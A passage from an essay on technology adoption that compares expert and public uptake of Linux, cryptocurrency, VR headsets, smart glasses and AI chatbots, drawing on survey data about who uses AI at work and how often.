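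The public followed about ten years after the BlackBerry phones of the early 2000s, as Dixon's rule predicts, but mostly bought phones with touchscreens. Someone who watched BlackBerry users could have correctly forecast that the public would want email and the internet on a phone, but been wrong about the kind of phone.

Many later owners also use smartphones in place of home broadband, which the first professionals didn't need to do. In 2026, 16 per cent of adults had a smartphone but no broadband at home. The share was 29 per cent among people with household incomes below $30,000 and 7 per cent among those with $100,000 or more.

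### Builders of the new platform and experts in the old one

The researchers at Xerox and the iPhone's jailbreakers were enthusiasts who adopted a new platform early and spent their time making it do more. Many people who were skilled with command lines or thumb keyboards switched later, because the new platform was at first worse for the work they did most and they had already put effort into learning the old one. Beginners gained more from not having to memorise commands, and they had no scripts to give up.

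*Creating Interaction Scenarios With a New Graphical User Interface* (2012) describes a small experiment with software for designing interactions. The experts showed little commitment to the graphical tool and tended to assess it on behalf of non-experts. Three of them preferred to write programs, but they gave the tool good marks because they thought it would suit people who weren't computer scientists. Their opinion about other people might have been a better forecast than their own preference, which would have been misleading.

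Software designers can also misjudge what the public needs. Good (1988), in *Software Usability Engineering*, explained that designers at Digital Equipment Corporation and elsewhere had often relied on their own taste. That might work when the users were software engineers, but by the 1980s many users had needs that had little in common with the designers'. Good's group instead visited customers at work and watched beginners try early versions of its software. Users tested 15 versions of one text editor over 21 months.

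The two groups also overlap. The researchers who built the Alto knew the older systems well, and about half of Pournelle's experienced hackers loved the Macintosh. Skill with the old platform gave people reasons to hold back, but curiosity about the new one sometimes outweighed them.

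## Linux desktops, cryptocurrency and headsets: expert enthusiasm that spread little

Compilers, personal computers, the web, graphical interfaces and smartphones all came into general use, whatever experts first thought of them. Linux on desktop PCs, cryptocurrency and virtual reality headsets also attracted skilled enthusiasts, but most people still use none of them. Including these cases helps avoid the selection bias of studying only technologies that spread. None of the three failed completely, however. Linux became standard on computers that most people never see, many people bought cryptocurrency without ever spending it, and smart glasses began to sell well about ten years after Google gave up on its first pair.

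### Linux on supercomputers and desktops

Linus Torvalds, a student at the University of Helsinki, began Linux as a hobby and released it in 1991. Linux is a kernel, the part of an operating system that shares the processor, memory and storage among programs. Anyone can copy it for free and change its code. Others combined it with the rest of the software a computer needs, in packages called distributions.

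The TOP500 project ranks the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers twice a year. All 500 ran Linux by November 2017, according to the Linux Foundation's *Linux Runs All of the World's Fastest Supercomputers*, and the website Command Linux reports the same for November 2025. The November 2026 list included only 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026). LineShine, a Chinese machine that runs a Chinese Linux distribution called Kylin OS, stayed in first place. Linux also runs most of the servers behind websites and other online services.

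Its share of desktop computers is much smaller and surprisingly hard to measure. The usual source is StatCounter, a company that estimates shares from visits to websites. Pomeyrol (2026), in *Linux vuelve a superar el 6% de cuota en PC según StatCounter*, follows its worldwide figures through the year:

| 2026 | Linux share of desktop computers |
|---|---|
| May | 3.81% |
| June | 5.59% |
| July | 7.51% |
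| August | 8.76% |
| September | 4.54% |
| Latest figure, reported 2 December | 6.12% |

Linux's share more than doubled in three months and then fell by nearly half in one month, which is faster than people change operating systems. Harper (2026), in *Linux Desktop Market Share Surge Past 10% May Be AI Bot Driven*, points out that StatCounter counts page views and can't identify people, so an automated program that browses the web from a Linux machine raises the Linux share. StatCounter says it filters out bots, but Pomeyrol doubts that anyone outside the company knows whether it catches every AI agent. The category "unknown" also disappeared from StatCounter's table, so some of the rise may have come from relabelling.

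Valve surveys customers of Steam, its computer game shop, which provides a rough check on Linux's desktop share. Linux had 4.19 per cent of Steam users in November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Steam On Linux Use Back Above 4% During November 2026* (2026). Gamers aren't typical computer owners, but the survey does count real people. Linux's true desktop share seems likely to be around 4 to 6 per cent, 35 years after its first release.

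### Who chooses, who maintains and what software is missing

At a supercomputer centre, a few specialists choose the operating system for everyone. A physicist who runs calculations there may have no opinion about Linux but still counts as a user. Most desktop buyers don't choose an operating system either, because the manufacturer has already installed Windows or macOS. To use Linux, they usually have to replace a system that works.

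Specialists also gain more from being able to change the system. In Communications of the ACM, Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, says that a supercomputer's operators can apply fixes to Linux without waiting for a central development team. They can often reconfigure the network without restarting the whole machine. A centre with staff engineers can use these freedoms every week, but a family with one laptop mostly wants someone else to handle the fixes.

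The savings differ even more. A supercomputer consists of many connected computers, called nodes, and HPCwire (2013) reports that suppliers of operating systems commonly charged for each one. A centre that supported its own Linux paid no more for the operating system on a larger machine. At $100 a node, a commercial operating system for 10,000 nodes would cost $1 million, enough to pay several engineers for a year. The owner of a single PC would save at most $100 and would have to do their own technical support.

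The third difference was the software people needed. Researchers often write their own programs, and before Linux most supercomputers ran versions of Unix, an older operating system that Linux closely resembles, so moving those programs to Linux took relatively little work. PC owners were more likely to want Microsoft Office, Photoshop or a particular game, and the companies that made these had little reason to produce Linux versions for so few customers. The lack of programs then kept buyers away, as it had with CP/M.

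Valve has partly overcome this problem with the Steam Deck, a handheld games computer. It comes with SteamOS, a Linux distribution, and with software that runs many Windows games. According to the Slashdot report, SteamOS's share of Linux users on Steam rose sharply in November. Steam Deck owners got Linux with their games machine, much as schoolteachers and office workers got Windows with their PCs.

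Android did the same on a far larger scale. Google built it on the Linux kernel, and phone makers install and update it. *Usage share of operating systems* puts Android on 72 per cent of mobile devices, and on 39 per cent of all devices connected to the web in December 2025, against 30 per cent for Windows. Billions of people therefore use Torvalds's kernel through a phone with an app store, and very few of them need to know it is there. Linux enthusiasts had most enjoyed the freedom to open up the system and rearrange it, but Android users mostly lack that freedom because manufacturers lock many of these phones.

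### Cryptocurrency as an investment and as money

Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, started in January 2009. Its anonymous inventor had presented it as "electronic cash" that people could send to each other without a bank. Many computers keep copies of the same record of transactions, called a blockchain, and use the software's rules to decide which new transactions to accept. But people who expect a currency to rise sharply in value have a good reason not to spend it. In May 2010 a programmer, Laszlo Hanyecz, paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. By late 2013 a single bitcoin had sold for more than $1,000, a price at which those 10,000 would have been worth over $10 million.

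Dixon applied his weekend rule to Bitcoin in the 2013 essay that introduced the rule. *Hobbyists* (2013), a post by the investor Fred Wilson on the blog AVC, quotes Dixon's list of hobbies with momentum, which included "math-based currencies like Bitcoin", new kinds of database, internet-connected household objects, 3D printing, touch-free controls, and small-scale hardware of the sort people fund on Kickstarter. Wilson added that his firm had invested in most of them, and wondered whether they were already the hobbies of the past few years. That is a problem for anyone using the rule, because some of the ten years may be over by the time investors can name a hobby.

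Dixon's ten years ended in March 2023. The US central bank surveys households every year, and the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) gives the share of adults who used cryptocurrency in the previous 12 months:

| Use | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it or held it as an investment | 11% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Bought something or made a payment | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
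| Sent money to friends or family | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Any use | 12% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 10% |

At the ten-year mark, about one adult in 14 had used cryptocurrency in any way, and about one in 100 had paid for something with it. The share holding it has since partly recovered but is still below its 2021 level, and the share paying with it has hardly changed. Because the survey is online, the true figures may be a little lower.

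Another survey that the Federal Reserve cites, from 2024, found even lower use of cryptocurrency for payment. In a single month, 0.3 per cent of adults paid for something with cryptocurrency, compared with 83 per cent who used cash and 72 per cent who used a credit card. Bitcoin's inventor described it as a means of payment, but the people who adopted it have mostly treated it as an investment.

Few people who paid with cryptocurrency did so mainly because they distrusted banks, though dislike of banks had motivated many early enthusiasts. Among the 2 per cent of adults who made such payments, the most common main reason was that the recipient preferred it (26 per cent), followed by speed (19 per cent) and privacy (17 per cent). Only 7 per cent chose distrust of banks, which is perhaps one or two in every thousand adults.

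Programmers enjoyed building a form of money that no bank or government could control. For most Americans, a bank's control is partly a benefit, because the bank can reverse a mistaken or fraudulent payment. Among people who had experienced cryptocurrency fraud, 65 per cent lost money they never got back, about twice the 31 per cent among those who had experienced debit card fraud. The two groups may have experienced different kinds of fraud, so the payment method may not explain the whole gap, but shoppers with a working debit card still have little reason to switch.

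Some people do have a reason to use cryptocurrency for payments. In a survey of American households, 6 per cent of adults without a bank account used it for transactions, compared with 2 per cent of those with one. A third of those who sent it to friends or family made at least one transfer abroad. Such payments may well be more useful in countries with unreliable banks or high inflation, which the survey didn't cover.

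### Dixon's case for blockchains and his critics

By 2024 Dixon ran Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency business. Karpf, in *Read Write Own, Reviewed*, describes him as the biggest single funder of blockchain projects. In his book *Read Write Own*, published that January, Dixon repeats the weekend rule and argues that blockchains matter for much more than money.

a16z crypto's *16 insights from New York Times bestseller Read Write Own* reproduces the main steps of the argument. A company that controls a social network or an app shop can change the rules after people have come to depend on it. Nobody owns email, by contrast, so the benefits of its growth go to the people who use it. Dixon thinks blockchains can give new networks the same quality, because their software can commit in advance to how it will behave. Users and developers could own part of the network through tokens, which are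 digital units of ownership, and the network could charge them lower fees than a company would. He compares asking what problems blockchains solve with asking what steel solves that wood doesn't. Builders can make a house from either, but steel made taller buildings possible.

Dixon (2024), in *Top crypto investor Chris Dixon on ‘the computer versus the casino’*, attributes the speculation to one of two cultures in crypto. People in "the computer" culture see blockchains as a way to build new networks, while those in "the casino" mainly want to make money by trading. On this view, the Federal Reserve's figures mostly measure the casino, and the platform is still at an early stage, like the PC in the 1980s.

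Roberts (2024) took Chris Dixon's argument seriously in *In 'Read Write Own,' venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case*, but Molly White, a software engineer who writes about the industry's failures, did not. In Citation Needed's *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, she objects that the book doesn't identify a single blockchain project that has provided a large-scale service other than speculation. The nearest example is Helium, a wireless network that pays people in tokens to run its equipment. White reports that it was earning about $1,150 a month in usage fees while investors valued the company at $1.2 billion. The book doesn't mention that Dixon's firm had invested in Helium.

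Dixon responds to the delay by arguing that new platforms can take decades, citing PCs, mobile phones, virtual reality headsets and AI. White accepts this for hardware, which often has to become smaller or cheaper before the public wants it, and adds that recent AI systems also depended on better chips. Blockchains didn't depend on a similar hardware advance, and Dixon doesn't explain what delayed them.

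White's objection is the stronger one, although Dixon could fairly reply that uncertain regulation discouraged useful projects. The distinction between computer and casino is hard to test because, as White complains, supporters can assign any embarrassing project to the casino. In 2013 Dixon gave Bitcoin as his example of a smart people's hobby, but in a later interview with a16z he said that Bitcoin and memecoins (tokens based on internet jokes) were not what crypto meant to "the smart people working in the space". The rule can't be proved wrong if the hobby can be redefined ten years later.

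### Oculus, Google Glass and Apple Vision Pro

Virtual reality headsets cover the eyes and show a three-dimensional scene that shifts as the wearer's head turns. Companies sold them in the 1990s with little success. Palmer Luckey, who had collected and rebuilt old headsets as a teenager, founded Oculus and in August 2012 asked for $250,000 on Kickstarter, a website where people fund products before they exist. About 9,500 people pledged $2.4 million. A $300 pledge bought a kit for software developers, with a low-resolution screen and few programs to run. Backers enjoyed feeling as if they were inside a computer-generated place, and many wanted to build such places themselves.

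Andreessen Horowitz led a $75 million investment in Oculus in December 2013, and a few months later Facebook, now Meta, agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion. The investors had profited from a hobbyists' technology two years before Oculus sold its first consumer headset. An investor can therefore make a lot of money by following Dixon's rule even when the public hasn't adopted the technology.

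That first consumer headset cost $599 in 2016 and needed a powerful PC. Meta's later Quest headsets cost less and didn't need a PC, and the company had sold nearly 20 million of them by early 2023, according to remarks to staff that The Verge reported. That is a respectable business in games, but phone makers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, and few people use a headset for work or everyday phone tasks. Most people don't need immersion to read email, and covering the eyes makes it harder to watch a child or talk to a colleague.

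Google Glass was a light frame that left the eyes uncovered, with a camera and a tiny display above the right eye that could show messages and directions. In 2013 Google began selling it for $1,500 to developers and to people who had won the right to buy one in a contest. Google opened sales to other Americans in 2014, ended them in January 2015, and never published how many it had sold.

The first buyers of Google Glass liked having information in view and taking pictures with their hands free. Other people could already do most of this by taking out a phone. They also had to put up with someone else's camera pointing at them, and some bars and cinemas banned the device. Google kept selling a version to businesses until 2023 for jobs such as assembling machinery, where workers need both hands while following instructions. Employers could pay for a tool that solved a particular problem at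 work, as they had with mobile email on the BlackBerry.

Apple's Vision Pro, which went on sale in the United States in February 2024, had much better screens than the early Oculus kits and let the wearer see the room through cameras. It cost $3,499, weighed more than 600 grams and ran on a separate battery. Apple hasn't published sales figures, but outside estimates for 2024 are below 500,000 headsets. Even that many at full price would have brought in about $1.7 billion, less than 0.5 per cent of Apple's annual revenue.

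Enthusiasts admired the Vision Pro's precise eye and hand controls and its huge virtual screen for films and work. But most people already owned a television and a laptop, which they could use for hours without wearing a headset. Netflix and YouTube also offered no Vision Pro app at launch, and because the headset had so few owners, other companies had as little reason to write software for it as for desktop Linux.

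### Smart glasses in 2026

The glasses that eventually sold well do much less than the Vision Pro. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban, released the Ray-Ban Meta in October 2023. The glasses look like ordinary Ray-Bans and have a camera, speakers and microphones, but no display. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* reports that the companies had sold 2 million pairs by February 2025. In 2025 as a whole they sold more than 7 million, including Oakley models, which was more than three times the 2024 total.

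Llamas and Ubrani (2025), analysts at the research firm IDC, expected makers to ship 14.5 million headsets and smart glasses of all kinds in 2025. If both figures are about right, the two companies' glasses made up nearly half of that total. In June, IDC (2026) forecast that makers would ship 13.6 million pairs of smart glasses without a display in 2026 and 27.3 million in 2030. It expected smart glasses to sell for an average of about $376 in 2026, a quarter of what Google Glass had cost.

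Growth has slowed since that forecast. EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearable devices rose 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that includes glasses that help people hear, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report from October, confirms that sales of the Ray-Ban Meta grew more slowly than earlier in the year. Google planned to try AI glasses again by the end of 2026. One slower quarter does not show that demand has peaked, but it makes a steady doubling by 2030 less certain.

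White's point about hardware helps explain why smart glasses got a second chance. In ten years, cameras, batteries and chips improved enough to fit into a frame that people would wear anyway. The makers also dropped the display, which had been the most exciting part of Glass for developers. Buyers got sunglasses that could take photographs, play music and answer questions aloud, and that were still useful to someone who rarely used these functions. These glasses are closer to a phone accessory than to the new platform that Google had hoped developers would build on.

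People have objected to the camera since Glass, and they still do. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, recommended clearer signals to show when glasses are recording. In September, Meta and EssilorLuxottica announced a thinner, lighter model without a camera, according to Borsa Italiana's *EssilorLuxottica*. They also began selling a more advanced pair with a display in Britain and Canada, and planned to add France, Italy and Germany. Sales of the display model will be better evidence of whether Google was early in 2013 or most people don't want a screen in front of their eyes.

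## AI chatbots: a platform the public reached almost as soon as experts

ChatGPT is a chatbot, an AI system that people use by typing or speaking to it in conversation. People could try it by opening a web page, whereas they had to buy and wear a new device to try a headset or smart glasses. The AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots. Programmers had been able to use similar AI models since June 2020, so experts were only about two and a half years ahead of the public.

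### Programmers' access to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a large language model, through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A developer's program sent GPT-3 some text, called a prompt, and received a likely continuation. Developers paid by the amount of text processed, and until November 2021 they had to join a waiting list.

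Account holders could also type prompts into a test page, so using GPT-3 didn't require programming. But writing a good prompt took skill, because the model was trained to continue text and often failed to follow instructions. Someone who asked for a letter to a landlord might get a list of similar writing exercises. Experienced users instead wrote the beginning of a document in which the answer would come next. To turn rough notes into formal sentences, for example, they typed two or three notes with their formal versions, added a new note, and let the model continue the pattern.

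Other people could use GPT-3 through products that developers built on it, such as a text adventure game and tools for drafting advertisements. OpenAI reported in March 2021 that more than 300 applications used the model and that tens of thousands of developers were building on its platform. None of these applications attracted users to GPT-3 the way VisiCalc had attracted buyers to the Apple II.

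### A free web page and a conversation

Prompting became easier before ChatGPT appeared. In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained to follow instructions the default in its API. ChatGPT used a model from a series that had finished training early that year, and developers could already use similar models. OpenAI trained the model further on conversations, so a user could ask a question, object to the answer and get a revised one.

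The bigger change was who could use it. ChatGPT was free, worked in an ordinary browser and had no waiting list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a million people had signed up within five days. The underlying model was hardly new, so the price and the awkward way of using it had probably kept most people away before. But the model's quality mattered too. A free chat page built on the GPT-3 of 2020 would have failed to follow many instructions and might well have disappointed the same public.

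ChatGPT also spread quickly because people already had the computers, phones and internet connections it needed. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that overall use of generative AI grew faster than use of PCs or the internet had. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, the analyst Benedict Evans calls such comparisons skewed, because nobody had to buy a thousand-dollar device or wait for a telephone company to install broadband before using generative AI.

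The first users still weren't typical of the public. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the early adopters of generative AI closely resembled those of PCs in education and occupation. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, about 80 per cent of ChatGPT's active users in its first few months had typically masculine first names. By mid-2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine first names. Names don't indicate technical skill, but the change suggests that a fairly narrow group used the product first, even though it was open to anyone.

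### Karpathy's argument about individuals and institutions

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, argues in his April 2025 essay *Power to the people* that language models reverse the usual path of a new technology. He says that electricity, computers, flight, the internet and GPS all started with governments or the military, then spread to companies and finally to individuals. New technologies are usually scarce and expensive, and take specialised skill to use. ChatGPT, by contrast, was cheap or free and understood ordinary language. It had 400 million weekly users when he wrote, and he thought individuals were benefiting much more than companies or governments.

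He gives three reasons why organisations benefited less:

- Language models know a fair amount about almost everything but make mistakes. A company that already employs lawyers and programmers gets slightly more productive lawyers and programmers. An individual is an expert in one subject at most, so passable help with a contract or a program lets them do something new.
- An organisation's work has to fit with old software, security procedures, privacy rules and the law, and an employee who relies on an invented fact could lose their job.
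- Large organisations change slowly because of office politics, bureaucracy and the cost of retraining staff.

Karpathy warned that this could change once paying more got people a much better model. He wrote that Bill Gates used the same GPT-4o as everyone else, although OpenAI was already selling a $200-a-month subscription with a stronger reasoning mode.

The usual path Karpathy describes is about institutions, while the claim that experts adopt first is about skill, so a technology can fit one without fitting the other. The Altair reached individuals first, but they were experts, while the Minitel went straight from a state telephone company to the public. GPT-3 departed from Karpathy's path by spreading among individual developers and small companies, but it still reached experts first. His essay therefore contradicts the expert-first claim only where he points out that using ChatGPT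 took no special skill. Language models were also not the first technology to reach individuals before most companies, since the Altair had already done so.

### What people ask ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. Only 4.2 per cent of messages were about computer programming, a share that might have been higher if the public had simply copied the experts. Nearly 80 per cent were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and by the end of the period more than 70 per cent had nothing to do with work.

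The programming figure understates how much programmers used AI, because the study covered ChatGPT's consumer plans and left out the API, which many coding tools use to access OpenAI's models. Technical help fell from about 12 per cent of messages in July 2024 to about 5 per cent a year later, and the researchers suggest that programmers may have moved to such tools. Still, the study is good evidence that most people came to ChatGPT for reasons other than programming.

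A poll of American voters found much the same. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from a research group that tracks AI, reports what people who had used AI in the past week had done with it:

| Use in the past week | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Looking up information | 58% |
| Writing assistance | 32% |
| Advice | 30% |
| Technical tasks | 18% |
| Images, audio or video | 17% |
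| Self-expression | 16% |

The 18 per cent who did technical tasks can't be compared directly with the 4.2 per cent of messages about programming. Technical tasks are a broader category than programming, and the poll counted people rather than messages. Someone who asked one technical question and 20 others would be included in the 18 per cent, but only one in 21 of their messages would be technical.

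AI use varied widely by age. About 34 per cent of voters aged 65 and over had used AI in the past week, roughly the share of that age group that was online in 2007.

### Which workers use AI

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on occupations. It uses a survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and its analysis covers nearly 14,000 workers. Each worker gave a job title and then saw the ten most important tasks for that occupation, taken from a government-sponsored database of about 2,000 tasks. Workers marked the tasks they performed, 4.7 on average, and those who used AI marked the ones it regularly helped with.

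The respondents belonged to an online panel that pays people to answer surveys, so they may be unusually comfortable with technology. The researchers weighted the answers to match the working population, and their estimate of ChatGPT use was close to one from a survey that recruited people by postal address.

In May 2026, 62 per cent of adults in this age range used generative AI, up from 45 per cent in August 2024. The share of workers using it for their jobs rose from 33 to 45 per cent over the same period. These were the occupations with the highest and lowest shares across the four rounds:

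| Occupation | Use AI at work |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% |
| Information security analysts | 85.4% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82.4% |
| Computer programmers | 81.2% |
| Public relations specialists | 80.4% |
| Personal financial advisers | 79.7% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% |
| Software developers | 78.8% |
| Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
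| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% |

The top four occupations are all in computing, which fits the claim that experts adopt first. But public relations specialists were about as likely to use AI as software developers. Like the accountants who bought VisiCalc, they could immediately use the new tool for a large part of their job, which in their case is writing. The figures count anyone who uses AI for work at all, so a publicist who occasionally drafts a press release with it counts the same as a developer who runs coding agents all day.

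Bick and colleagues also compared actual use with predictions based on what AI should be able to do in each occupation. They predicted that 54 per cent of receptionists and 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 per cent of medical secretaries did. Workers in these jobs often handle confidential records and have little freedom to change how they work. Use was much higher than predicted among special education teachers (70.9 per cent) and construction equipment operators (60.7 per cent). Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the study included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a share based on 20 people could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points.

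### "Widespread but shallow"

The researchers describe AI use at work as "widespread but shallow". After weighting occupations by the number of people in them, they found that in more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least one in five workers used AI, but in about 60 per cent, fewer than half did. Rates were even lower for individual tasks. Fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them, and the highest rate was 61.3 per cent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

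In many jobs, some people use AI and others doing nearly the same work do not. A worker's detailed occupation explained less than a fifth of the variation in who used it. The task itself explained 11 per cent of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raised this only to 13 per cent, but accounting for the individual worker raised it to 44 per cent. Some people used AI for many of their tasks and others for few or none, whatever the tasks were.

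One possible reason is that people learn from experience. Among workers who used AI for at least one task, those who had already been using it six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. But the earlier users may have been more interested in AI from the start, so a second, less direct test measured how often other people used AI for the rest of a worker's tasks. A manager whose duties include preparing research reports has more reason to learn about AI than one whose duties are mostly face to face, even if both also write schedules. If learning carries over between tasks, the first manager should be more likely to use AI for the schedules too.

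The results fit this explanation. Among people in the same broad occupation, using AI for an extra 10 per cent of their other tasks raised the chance that they used it for a given task by about 5.5 percentage points. The test relies on enthusiasts not seeking out the tasks AI is best at, but some probably do. If the effect is real, many workers are like the Iowa farmers who had planted a trial plot of hybrid corn but not yet the whole farm.

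So far AI takes up a small part of working time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) estimates from the same survey that workers used AI for 6.3 per cent of all work hours in May 2026 and saved time equal to 2.2 per cent of all work hours. The 45 per cent who used AI therefore spent an average of about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week using it.

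Time savings vary widely around the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20,000 workers in the summer of 2026. The 9 per cent who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. In information and technology, 74 per cent of workers said they saved at least an hour a week, compared with 26 per cent in health care and social assistance. People are poor at estimating time saved, and the online sample wasn't random, but those problems alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

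### Businesses and their employees

Karpathy's claim that organisations lag behind individuals seems to fit government figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts the latest figure at 25 per cent, with 28.2 per cent expecting to use it within six months. The share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

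Older figures from this survey aren't comparable. Before November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The survey also gives a small shop the same weight as a large company. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth firm has 910. If only the largest uses AI, 10 per cent of firms use it, but they employ 91 per cent of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighting firms by employment raised the figure to 32 per cent. This difference in counting accounts for much of the apparent gap between businesses and workers.

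Some of the gap may be real, because employees can use AI that their employer doesn't provide. In Epoch AI's 2025 poll, 36 per cent of recent AI users had used it for work, but about 18 per cent said their job provided a chatbot. Another 18 per cent weren't sure, so the poll suggests but doesn't prove that a lot of use was independent.

By 2026 many employers had caught up with individual users. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 49 per cent of US employees said their organisation had integrated AI, close to the 53 per cent who used it at work at least a few times a year. Karpathy may have described an early stage that lasted only a few years. His point about benefits has held up better, since 65 per cent of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said it had made them more productive, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how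 their organisation worked.

Employees mostly describe modest changes in their work from using AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. An earlier Gallup article, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), found that people who used AI for coding and automation reported the largest productivity gains, although writing, research and problem-solving were more common uses.

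### Weekly users and daily users

In 2025 Evans asked why so many people who knew how to use chatbots used them only once a week. By his reading of the surveys, 5 to 15 per cent of people used one every day, and at least twice as many used one weekly. He recalled that when social media was new, people soon stopped trusting weekly and monthly figures, because someone who used WhatsApp or Instagram only once a month wasn't getting much from it. Altman, however, always announced ChatGPT's weekly users.

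Evans offered several possible explanations. People might need time to change their habits, or the technology might need a better product, as mobile internet did before the iPhone. Chatbots might also suit only some people, while most would use AI as a feature of other software.

Three surveys from 2026 differ on how large the gap is now. They are Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, one by Epoch AI with the polling company Ipsos, and one by Gallup.

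| Survey | All users counted | Daily users | Daily users as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 49% of adults use chatbots | 24% | 49% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, March | 50% of adults used an AI service in the past week | about 8% | 16% |
| Gallup, August | 32% of employees use AI at work a few times a week or more | 16% | 50% |

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as daily use. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Ipsos (2026) asked on how many days they had used AI in the past week. Among those who had used it that week, 49 per cent said two to five days. Someone who uses ChatGPT every working day but never at weekends might call themselves a daily user in Pew's survey but fall into this group in Ipsos's. Still, 34 per cent of the past week's users had used AI on only one day, so Evans's weekly users do exist.

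Polls also disagree about the total. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that 65 per cent of adults had used an AI platform in the past week in May, 15 percentage points more than Epoch AI and Ipsos found in March. Use probably didn't grow that fast in two months, so differences in the questions or samples must explain much of the gap. A trend within one survey is more reliable. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, gives Gallup's figures for August 2025, which can be set beside those for August 2026:

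| Use of AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |

Among people who used AI at least a few times a week, the share who used it daily rose from 43 to 50 per cent. This supports Evans's first explanation, that habits take time to form, but the change is gradual. Bick and colleagues found that average hours of AI use per user at work stayed flat from late 2024 to May 2026. New users may use AI less, which would hide any increase among people who started earlier.

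The public began using chatbots soon after experts did, but daily use is still highest in industries where computers are already central to the job. Gallup puts it at 44 per cent in technology, 29 per cent in finance and 24 per cent in professional services, and between 8 and 17 per cent in every other industry.

Daily use may also be too strict a test. Evans's comparison with messaging apps suits products people use to keep in touch, but many people who do their accounts once a month still find a spreadsheet valuable. A chatbot that helps someone understand a medical letter can be useful even if they don't get another letter like it the next week.

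### AI inside search and office software

Evans's last explanation suggests that surveys of chatbot use may miss much of AI's spread. He recalled that in 2000 everyone asked telecoms analysts to name the killer application for 3G, the first mobile networks designed for fast data. It turned out to be the internet itself, in a form people hadn't expected. AI could similarly reach most people through the search engines, messaging and word processors they already use.

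This was already happening by late 2025. Epoch AI cites the AI mode in Google Search and the assistant Meta had built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Meta claimed the assistant had a billion monthly users, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many had chosen to use it and how many had triggered it once by accident.

Most surveys measure the use of AI built into other software poorly. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), conducted in October, told respondents to think of consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because people may not think of an automatic writing suggestion as generative AI.

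When a search engine adds an AI answer to every results page, its users encounter the technology without having to learn about it, hear a recommendation or decide to try it. Billions of people came to use Linux in much the same way, through Android phones. Counting everyone who sees an AI answer as an adopter would therefore largely measure Google's reach rather than demand for AI. Supplying a tool also doesn't ensure that people use it. In Gallup's August survey, 49 per cent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 32 per cent used it a few times a week or more.

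## Coding agents: software developers as the first heavy users

Many people use a chatbot only a few days a week, but AI is now part of most software developers' working day. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, reports that 73 per cent of respondents who used AI coding tools used them daily. About a third of daily AI users spent at least four hours a day using these tools.

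The public took up chatbots almost as soon as experts did. Coding agents look more like the older platforms, because professional programmers adopted them first and still use them most. But some programmers started much sooner than others, and measuring how much the tools help is harder than most of them expected.

### From Copilot to Claude Code

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. Copilot suggested the next few lines of code inside the programmer's editor, and the programmer could accept them with a keystroke, change them or ignore them. It ran on Codex, a model related to GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code. GitHub later added a chat window and a mode in which Copilot could carry out longer tasks.

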